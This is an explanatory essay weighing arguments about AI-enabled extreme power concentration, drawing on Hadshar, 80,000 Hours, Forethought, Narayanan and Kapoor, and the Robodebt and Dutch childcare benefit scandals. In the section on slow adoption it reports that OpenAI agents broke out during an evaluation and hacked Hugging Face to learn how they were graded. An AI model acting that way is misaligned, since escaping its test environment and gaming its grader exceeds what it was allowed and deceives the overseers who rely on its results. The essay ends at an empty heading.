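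If a company's AI systems changed faster than people could study them, the public could struggle to understand information about them while it was still useful, even if the company published everything. Those with the best AI could use it to keep up, so they would have an advantage even if they hid nothing. Hadshar suspects that competition will push developers to improve military and research systems before they improve tools that help people make sense of events. Rapid change also weakens the public's demands, because an election every four or five years is a slow way to respond to technology that changes every few months.

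Biased AI advisers can make it harder for people to judge the answers they get. Hadshar expects people to rely increasingly on AI systems for news, advice and summaries of what institutions do. A company could train such a system to favour its own interests, or careless training could bias it by accident. Someone could then ask the right question and be reassured by the answer when she should have been alarmed.

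Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, found this implausible, since most people would not expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people also had every reason to distrust the internet but learned to believe much of what they read there. She agrees that very obvious bias might do little harm, because people would stop using the systems. She worries about milder bias in a world that produces too much information for anyone to follow without AI. She is also more concerned about journalists and judges, who check power on everyone else's behalf, than about the general public.

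A biased adviser could do more harm when there are fewer independent alternatives. Suppose five newspapers search government documents using unrelated AI systems, each with a 20 per cent chance of missing a scandal. All five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all used the same system and it made the same mistakes for each of them, they would all miss it one time in five. Each newspaper's own chance of missing the scandal would still be 20 per cent, so its editor might never notice the difference.

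Persuasion campaigns aim to weaken public demand for action. People may know what is happening and understand it but still fail to unite, or their representatives may refuse to act. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI-powered lobbying campaign tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and expert AI help for the next election. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how powerful such techniques will be, and that people's defences may already be quite good. Experiments can help settle these questions, but they would need to test legislators under pressure as well as ordinary voters reading a message.

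80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference the least well studied of the three processes and warns that its list may include things that turn out not to be problems. It also doubts that interference alone would cause extreme power concentration. That seems right, because confusing the public removes an obstacle to taking power but doesn't provide the money or force needed to rule.

Hadshar would nevertheless work on this problem first, because better public understanding would help against seizures of power, economic domination and other dangers from AI. She is fairly hopeful about part of it, since AI could make fact-checking and forecasting much cheaper, and she expects people to understand more with AI than without it. But the rich and powerful may gain more. Today, a rich person who wants to find something out still has to wait for human researchers. With AI, they could put a huge number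 of copies of a system to work at once.

### Why widespread opposition might not be enough

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful now, since they could lose out to whoever came first. Qureshi's main remaining doubt, which she put to Hadshar, was that the majority ought to be able to prevent an outcome that nearly everybody opposes.

People who share an opinion may not know they share it. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups depend mainly on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Few want a bloodbath, so most go along with whichever side they think will win. Suppose ten officers all privately oppose a takeover, but each will resist only if he expects at least five of the others to join him. If each expects only three to resist, nobody does, and everyone takes the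 silence as proof that the takeover has support. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

The same dynamic protects established democracies. Soldiers there expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution, so a general who planned a coup would expect to fail. A free press and open meetings help in a similar way, by letting people discover how many others agree with them. Without them, p in the condition p × L > C can be very low even when everybody disapproves.

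Hadshar gives several other reasons why the majority might lose. Events might move too fast for institutions to respond. People might have more urgent worries, such as war, unemployment or a dispute over whether AI systems deserve rights. AI could also make owners of capital so rich that they stop caring about their political influence. She points out that companies and governments already compete for dominance in AI, although restraint might be better for nearly all of them.

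Hadshar's point about money differs from her others because people who knowingly trade political influence for wealth have noticed what they are giving up, and they may want the trade. It is harder to defend when it harms other people. Hadshar mentions children who would inherit no political rights and people in poor countries who own no capital.

The speed of AI progress also complicates her argument. She thinks gradual manipulation of what people believe matters more when progress is slower, because it takes time to turn influence over information into power. But slower progress also gives journalists, courts and rivals longer to notice. She says she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but she doesn't find that pace plausible.

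Hadshar also accepts that people would "fight tooth and nail" if they could easily see power concentrating and had nothing more pressing to deal with. Resistance therefore depends heavily on whether people can see it happening. Rival AI companies have the staff, systems and motive to watch one another, which makes a secret takeover by one company less likely while several have similar capabilities. They would be less help against a head of state who bought AI from all of them.

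Public opinion alone would be weak evidence of whether this was happening, because a lack of alarm could mean either that there is nothing to be alarmed about or that the concealment is working. Better evidence would be the gap between the systems a company uses and those it releases, and the number of people who can use the best ones.

Raising the alarm also has risks. 80,000 Hours warns that people who believe their rivals are about to seize power may try to seize it first. Hadshar originally wrote a profile about AI-enabled coups and changed the subject partly because "extreme power concentration" sounded duller and less likely to start a political fight. She hopes a calmer tone will make a broad coalition possible, but it may also mean that fewer people hear about the problem.

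### Restraining both companies and governments

Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power, but it could also make it easier for officials to do so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has a 4 per cent chance of taking over and the government a 2 per cent chance. If new oversight powers cut the company's chance to 1 per cent but raise the government's to 5 per cent, the total is still 6 per cent. A reform could easily have this result and still look successful to someone considering only the risk from the company. Weakening the government has the opposite problem, because companies would face less resistance.

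Hadshar doesn't think there is a reliable answer to whether a government or a company would be worse as a dictator. She says that if people had to choose between the US government and Google as dictator of the world, some would pick Google because they think it would be more competent. Others would pick the government because it represents people and faces stronger checks. She compares the task to writing the US Constitution, where each new power needed something to balance it.

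Forethought wants to divide control between governments and AI companies so that neither can act alone. Their contracts could let each veto especially dangerous projects, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. Forethought also advises against merging the leading AI projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Without competitors, a single project would have less reason to release its best systems, and outsiders might lack the skill to inspect them. If a government merged the projects anyway, Forethought would want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the combined project.

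The choice between companies and governments is not so stark, because a government has several branches. Giving a president more control over AI companies is risky, but it is much less risky to give a parliamentary committee the means to examine both the companies and the president. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. Hadshar would add courts and investigative journalists. Forethought would vary access according to what a system can do.

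| What the AI can do | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Plan and advise on strategy | The public in most cases; otherwise company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Carry out AI research | Company staff and auditors |
| Find and fix weaknesses in computer systems | At first, only people protecting critical systems, with several bodies monitoring them |
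| Develop weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |

If everyone were locked out of a dangerous system, an insider who found a way around the lock would be the only person with access. This is the situation Forethought most wants to avoid, so a total lockout might be less safe than these arrangements even if it looks safer.

A committee with a good AI system could search a company's records for contradictions, or check whether a minister's economic forecast depended on an odd assumption. That would help it ask questions, but it would still need legal powers to obtain the records and impose a penalty. It would also need enough computing power. If a company could run a million copies of a model and the committee could run only a hundred copies of the same model, the company would have 10,000 times as much AI labour.

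A committee investigating a company should not have to rely on that company's AI to interpret the evidence. It could use a competitor's system of similar quality, but a company with a very large lead would have no such competitor. Hadshar points out that tools that help the public to organise could also help people planning a coup.

A leader who wanted more power might try to abolish these arrangements. Forethought accepts this, but thinks some of them would be hard to remove once other powerful people relied on them. Many leaders might also never try to seize power unless they had an easy opportunity. If a committee had been using an AI system for years, a president would probably have to cut off the committee's access openly, and people would ask why.

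## The argument that opaque automated power is already here

Courts, ombudsmen and parliamentary committees have been dealing with automated decisions for years. Some writers think this record matters more than any scenario about superhuman AI. They argue that governments and companies already use automated systems to make decisions that people cannot effectively question, and that even a simple system can ruin someone's life.

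### Secrecy, participation and market power

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale made one of the best-known versions of this argument in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He described how companies in credit scoring, search and finance collect ever more detail about people who can find out very little about the companies. A company can restrict access to its information, or use trade-secret law to stop others from revealing it. If forced to disclose the information, it can hand over so many documents that nobody can find the important ones. None of this requires AI, and legislators could stop much of it.

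John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, was less hopeful about disclosure. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they govern can take part in them and follow the reasoning. An algorithm could therefore produce better decisions and still make a government less legitimate. Müller quotes his warning that such processes "constrain and limit opportunities for human participation". Danaher doubted that people could successfully resist these systems or be helped to keep up with them.

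In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the Australian philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who exercise power through algorithms must be able to explain themselves to the whole political community, not just to the person affected. A bank that uses an algorithm to reject an applicant might satisfy her by telling her that her income was slightly too low. Her fellow citizens would still need to know how the bank treated everyone else and whether it had any right to use the algorithm.

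Others are more worried about who owns the systems. Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argues that a handful of companies control the computing, data and labour that large AI systems need, and have influenced which research earns prestige and which careers pay. Myers West adds that where governments fail to coordinate, these companies set up their own forums for writing standards, which end up governing the industry.

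Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, describes the same process more broadly in *The Market Power of Technology* (2023). He argues that new technology gives companies market power, that American governments have let this power grow since the 1980s, and that the resulting wealth brings political influence. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, a United Nations economist, describes the last step of the process in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026). He argues that once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a company's AI, the company's choices about design, price and access can affect people much as public rules do.

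Kurz calls the present a second Gilded Age, comparing it to the period of corruption and monopoly that followed America's railway boom. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, makes the same comparison with figures. The United States spent 2.24 per cent of its output a year on railways between 1870 and 1890, and one estimate puts spending on AI data centres at 3.63 per cent a year from 2025 to 2032. The secret ballot and investigative journalism eventually helped to repair American democracy, which makes the comparison less gloomy, but the repair took decades and the railway owners still needed many workers.

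These writers would disagree about what to fix first. A monopoly lender that published everything would address much of Pasquale's complaint but very little of Kurz's. Breaking it into fifty small lenders, each with a secret scoring system, would do the opposite. Danaher might object to both if the systems were too complicated for people to follow.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The amount someone could claim depended on their fortnightly income, but the tax office supplied yearly figures. The Department of Human Services divided the yearly figure by 26, as Information Age explains, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to prove it wrong or pay.

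Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system would spread her A$26,000 evenly over the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. It would then count A$13,000 as undeclared income and calculate a debt she did not owe. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but most people on these benefits had irregular earnings.

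Officials had used averaging before, but only occasionally and usually with the person's agreement. Robodebt made it routine and reversed the burden of proof. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Fewer people paid money than received notices, probably because many never paid.

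Government staff were the first to question the scheme. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes how lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. That year, Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. Officials responded to the legal problem by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to Cabinet stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

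Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme as a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. By then the public was complaining too. The minister responsible answered critics by using information about individual welfare recipients in the media, which the royal commission later called an abuse of power.

Several bodies and advisers had a chance to stop the scheme:

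| Date | What happened | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated | Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled averaging unlawful in one person's case | The department did not appeal, but carried on averaging other people's incomes |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants at PwC had almost finished a critical report | The department never took delivery of it |
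| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent draft advice on the scheme's legality | Officials paid the bill but never had the advice finalised |
| February 2019 | The Ombudsman sent the head of the department a draft report with a section on the scheme's legality | She persuaded him to remove the section in March |

The Ombudsman could ask questions but relied on the departments for truthful answers. In his 2017 report, he gave substantial weight to a written assurance that the scheme was lawful, and the departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. The investigation may have done more harm than no investigation would have, because it gave the government what looked like an independent endorsement.

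Two lawsuits finally forced the government to respond. Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato sued in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging in both cases, but it needed legal advice to defend them. Its own lawyers thought Masterton had good prospects of winning, and it was advised in October that it had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging. This was about five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after the tribunal's ruling.

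A full explanation took much longer. In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. They included the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme. The commissioner found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, as quoted in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a short overview of the commission's report written by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

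The government is still paying compensation. Services Australia reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, on top of about A$112 million that people received in 2022. AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. LSJ notes that the scheme was supposed to collect more than A$1 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. Between 2004 and 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Parents sometimes had to repay everything they had ever received because of a tiny mistake. For example, a mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Social workers removed over 1,600 children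 from affected families, though not necessarily because of the scandal in every case.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a more complicated system also used in this case, a self-learning model with which the tax office scored applications for risk from 2013. Nationality was one of its inputs. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, but the model gave them no reason for the scores. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but it was far from the only cause of the scandal, since officials had been making harsh repayment demands for years before they had it.

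Parents and their lawyers were among the first to object. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who began representing a group of parents in 2014, spent years trying to find out why the tax office had stopped their payments. In 2017, the National Ombudsman took up the case of 232 families and recommended compensation. A legal adviser inside the tax office reached a similar conclusion that year, but her memo did not become public until 2020. Some parents who asked the office for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

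Unlike Australia's Federal Court, which provided a remedy, the Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the tax office's strict reading of the law for years and changed its position only in October 2019. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered an "unparalleled wrong" (DutchNews, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The cabinet resigned a month later, more than six years after González Pérez had taken up the parents' cause.

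Parliament ordered a second investigation, using its toughest powers, to find out how this could have happened. The 2024 report blamed parliament itself, the courts, the benefits agencies and the media for contributing to a climate of suspicion around supposed fraudsters, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). The bodies that should have questioned the tax office had often wanted it to be stricter.

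Compensating parents has also been difficult. In June, NL Times (2026) reported a finding by the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Officials had assumed their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they decided to believe anyone who said no letter had come. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, and said it could not tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

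### How the two cases came to light

Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand. The scheme stayed closed to scrutiny because officials hid the legal advice and misled the people who asked about it. Better tools for explaining AI would therefore have made no difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in 2023 that the government make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. If the government had published the line "divide by 26" in 2015, those experts would have had a good chance of spotting the problem.

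Automation still mattered because it let the department make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. A tribunal hears one appeal at a time, and each successful appeal cost the department only that person's debt. L therefore stayed small in the condition p × L > C, and the department could keep losing individual cases indefinitely. Masterton and Amato raised L because a judgment in their favour would apply to everybody. This gave the department a strong incentive to settle with them quietly, which it tried to do.

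Neither country could rely on any one institution. Courts ended the Australian scheme but prolonged the Dutch one, and Dutch members of parliament eventually exposed a policy that parliament had encouraged. Having several bodies that can investigate independently helps, even if each is mediocre, because one may see what the others have missed or don't want to see.

People can study Robodebt and the Dutch scandal only because both came to light, so they are not evidence that hidden schemes usually do. Nobody knows how many similar schemes are still running or ended undetected. Both scandals also involved large sums of money that people knew they had lost. People would have much less reason to complain about a system that quietly failed to offer them a job or a benefit.

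### Private companies and unexplainable models

Some of the methods that worked against these governments would be harder to use against a company. The Attorney-General's Department's summary was released under freedom-of-information law, which generally covers public bodies. Neither voters nor a parliament can vote out a company's board as they can a government. But inquiries can investigate companies, as the Hayne commission did when it examined misconduct in Australian banking. APRA's overview compares that commission's cost of A$70 million with the Robodebt commission's budget of about A$30 million.

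Courts can also force private companies to explain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The credit agency resisted explaining the score, claiming the details were trade secrets. The European Union's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used the personal data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

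This is a big improvement on "the system decided", and it addresses the secrecy Pasquale described. But the Austrian court had referred the questions in 2022, so the customer waited about three years for an answer about a very small contract, and most people would have given up. The ruling also depends on the company being able to work out what its system did, which was possible for a credit score but might not be for a large neural network.

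A court may not need to understand a model to decide whether it is unlawful. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American jobseeker, Derek Mobley, alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at more than 100 employers. Workday denies this. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40, but did not rule on whether the software discriminates. Under American law, such a claim can succeed by showing that a practice puts older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage, even if nobody can say why the software rejected any particular person.

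The Australian department's own test in 2014 worked similarly. Its staff compared the averaged debts with hand-calculated ones, and could have done the same if the debts had come from a model nobody understood. This kind of test works well when there is a correct answer to compare with, but it is much harder when a model predicts who will commit fraud or be a good employee, because an applicant who was never hired has no job performance to measure. Anyone running such a test also needs the results for many people, and the company usually has them.

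Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks the law will increasingly fail even when there is good evidence. Companies can move across borders more easily than the agencies that regulate them, and many of them supply governments that would rather keep the details private. Veitch believes autonomous AI is even harder for the law to deal with, because it is not a legal person, has no intentions a court could judge, and isn't deterred by punishment. Its actions are therefore neither legal nor illegal, a condition Veitch calls "a-legality".

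Robodebt is a counterexample to part of this argument. The software that sent out the notices was not a legal person either, yet the Federal Court could readily decide whether the department's debts were lawful. A court can usually hold someone responsible for choosing to use a system, whatever the system does. Veitch's argument is stronger for AI agents that control their own money and run on computers spread across many countries. If nobody operates such an agent, or nobody can find whoever does, there may be no one to take to court.

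### Present harms and future dangers

Many writers in this camp think talk of superhuman AI distracts people from what companies and governments are doing now. Fortunato argues that the defining question may be whether democratic institutions still govern the systems people depend on, rather than whether machines become more intelligent than humans. Veitch suspects that AI's promoters talk about "bad actors" partly to divert attention from how the technology changes every state that adopts it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argue that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gain power and wealth.

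Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks, but no less worried about present ones such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. The finding may not apply to legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money and may well have to choose between the two.

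People who fear extreme power concentration have a good reason not to wait. Australia and the Netherlands could still hold inquiries, change governments and pay compensation, but in the extreme case that 80,000 Hours describes, nobody would have the power to do these things. The royal commission relied heavily on emails and testimony from officials such as Taylor. If AI systems had designed the scheme and answered the Ombudsman's letters, there might have been no worried compliance officer and far fewer people to question. The Australian case therefore supports the argument about replacing human staff, though it involved no advanced AI.

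Those who put present harms first can reply that these institutions failed for years at a much easier task. Ministers and officials had a tribunal ruling, a legal opinion and a public outcry before them, but kept dividing yearly income by 26. An ombudsman who cannot get a truthful answer about income averaging is unlikely to get one about a secret AI project. Fixing these failures would help regardless of which danger turned out to be greater. For example, the royal commission recommended a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman and a body to audit automated decisions.

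The two camps disagree more about the AI companies. Someone who fears a catastrophe may accept close cooperation between governments and a few leading developers, because that leaves fewer companies to watch. Myers West sees those companies as the problem and worries that they already write too many of their own rules.

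## The argument that power will stay dispersed and scrutiny will get easier

Arvind Narayanan also thinks that people using AI for their own ends are a bigger danger than AI itself, but he expects the danger to grow slowly enough for societies to respond. He and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think a "normal" technology can still have large effects. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions. He thinks its effects will take decades, which would give people plenty of time to shape them.

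If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. They think these harms could be extremely serious, though probably not a threat to humanity's existence. Their main reason for calm is that they expect society to have time to respond. Other arguments for calm are that rival companies may keep one another in check, AI may make it easier to examine the powerful, and most of today's powerful people would lose if one small group took over.

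### How slowly institutions change

An AI company can invent a better model in months. Other people then have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and ministries have to change how they work before it makes much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit. Electric power did little for productivity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and train workers differently.

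Change is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Organisations have good reason to be careful. Epic, an American health software company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

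In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old. More recently, the journalist Derek Thompson, who considers AI's dangers anything but normal, agreed that its effect on jobs had been slow. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that he pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

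If this continues, people will keep most of their leverage for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what systems should do and checking what they have done. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect competition to eliminate companies that keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think a company that required human approval for every action would either lose to its rivals or approve everything without checking. But companies can audit their systems, monitor them and build in automatic shut-offs, and they have a commercial reason to, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

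Such methods might keep AI under human control with few people involved. A ministry that replaced a thousand clerks with AI systems and ten auditors would still have people in charge of the machines, but far fewer who could refuse an order or warn a journalist.

### Where slow adoption offers little protection

Speed limits on the whole economy do not necessarily slow down one organisation. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can do damage with AI without the slow process of organisational adoption. A company that used AI to do its own research, as in the scenario of Stix and colleagues, or a president who used it against opponents could also avoid that process. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress itself.

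In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so everyone else has many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves. To find out which drugs or economic policies work, a secret system would probably have to test them on people, and societies are unlikely to let anyone do that very fast. By this reasoning, a company seeking power would have to act in the outside world, where others could notice and object.

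The argument is weakest for armies and police forces. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI because much of it is classified and it needs a separate analysis. But a government might replace many of its soldiers and police, who can now refuse orders, with AI long before AI transformed hospitals or factories. Statistics on working hours would give little warning of this.

Events in 2026 tested the claim that harm comes from deployment. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take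 basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

Proponents of this argument think much of it has held up. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. But a hacked company has good reason to complain, whereas outsiders might never notice if a company used AI to plan its lobbying or choose which officials to court. These incidents are therefore fairly good evidence that AI accidents come to light early, but much weaker evidence that a quiet build-up of power would.

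Institutions also have to respond once they notice a problem. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced automatic halts to trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these cases with social media, where regulators acted slowly and researchers still argue over which harms the products caused. Concentrated power is more like social media than like the other two cases. Even Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, continued for about five years after the first legal warning.

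Kapoor and Narayanan's main remedy is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. This requires legislatures, agencies and many others to work together, and the two writers concede that the American government is bad at this. In May 2026, they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and audits.

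Hadshar doubts that checks on power that evolved over centuries can keep up with AI. But she told Qureshi in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI advanced no further. So she and Narayanan disagree largely about how fast AI will change things, and the next few years should help settle that.

### Competition between AI companies

A company with strong competitors has trouble dictating terms. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the AI available to the public is at most a few months behind the best. They credit paid online access and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run.

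Using AI can also be very cheap. Zvi's *AI #189* lists the price of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, as 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. One price does not show a trend, and a small model is not the best available, but cost alone would keep few people in rich countries from using it. 80,000 Hours suggests that if competition stays strong, everyone could get increasingly capable AI, which might narrow the gap in what different people can do. More companies might also reach the frontier if success came to depend less on very expensive training.

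But if three companies take turns having the best model, the lead can change every few months without the public gaining any control. Customers can switch companies, which gives them some leverage over price and quality. Switching does not help them against practices all three share, such as keeping their training methods secret.

AI companies also depend on a few cloud companies for computing power. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali of Vanderbilt University warns that Amazon, Microsoft and Google make exclusive deals that block new competitors. Ali treats this as an old problem with known solutions. When railways controlled 90 per cent of coal transport in America, legislators regulated their prices. Legislators today could likewise make cloud companies serve all customers on equal terms, or break them up if necessary.

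The number of competitors could also fall. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that after a crash like the one that hit the railways, dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Narayanan himself warns in *Up the Stack* (2026), written with Akash Kapur, that businesses could become dependent on one supplier and struggle to leave as AI companies find ways to avoid selling an interchangeable product.

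Even a lead of a few months may matter a lot. In December 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that American companies' closed models had a "large capabilities lead", which could still amount to only a few months if AI is improving quickly. By Stix and colleagues' arithmetic, a company six months ahead could have algorithms three times as efficient as everyone else's. Thompson suggests that the first country whose AI could improve itself might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

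Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson from short leads. Restricting access to AI would delay others by only a few months, so they would rather invest in defences that work whoever has the technology. A lead is also hard to turn into lasting power if others soon catch up. This is a good reply unless the leader can use those months to pull further ahead, or never releases the system that matters.

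### Cheaper questions

Governments and companies produce far more documents than anyone has time to read. The Robodebt royal commission obtained over 958,000. At a guessed average of 1,000 words each, they would come to about 1.3 billion tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5 could read them all for about $130. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 31 years.

At prices like these, a residents' group could check every contract its council had published against the council's budget, and a local reporter could search a long bill for last-minute changes. A company that buried an embarrassing fact among thousands of documents, as Pasquale described, could no longer count on exhausting its critics. Hadshar thinks AI tools might also help people coordinate, and so make the majority much more powerful than in the past. That would raise p, and possibly L, in the condition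 p × L > C.

But the commission got those documents only because it had the legal power to demand them. A residents' group could not have read the 2014 legal advice while officials were withholding it, however much money the group had.

Researchers ran into the same limit in May 2026 when they examined Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found from Google's own public web page that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not defined what counted as human help. But they could not tell whether the agents had copied existing code, because Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs.

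Rabanser and colleagues want independent evaluators from universities, non-profits and governments to run these tests themselves. That would help check claims about what a product can do, because outsiders can test a product once they can use it. It would reveal much less about how a company uses AI internally or what deals its executives make.

Someone who finds evidence of wrongdoing may also need a lawyer. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in February 2026 that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. Even if it did, cheaper drafting would not shorten the wait for a judge, and might lengthen it by encouraging more people to sue. AI systems also make mistakes, so somebody has to check their findings before accusing a minister of fraud.

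### Powerful people who would lose

Most powerful people would also lose from extreme concentration of power, so they have a reason to resist it. 80,000 Hours adds that some would-be rulers might hold back from using AI to seize power because they fear it could turn on them. Rivals have helped to end tyrannies before. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union.

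Yet people with a lot to lose may still take the gamble. Suppose five companies each hold a fifth of the power over AI, and a race would leave one of them with all of it. An executive who thinks the five have equal chances would be swapping a guaranteed fifth for a one-in-five chance of everything, and a cautious person would refuse. An executive who puts his own chances at 40 per cent might prefer to race. All five executives could believe they have a 40 per cent chance, although their actual chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Hadshar says she is not counting on everyone suddenly becoming sensible, because they have not done so before.

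Rivals can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else. Five companies that feared one another might agree to divide the gains, and Hadshar worries that AI could eventually enforce such deals permanently. The public would then have no more say than if a single company ruled. Ordinary people benefit most from rivalry when the rivals need their support, as politicians do when they compete for votes.

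### Evidence for and against

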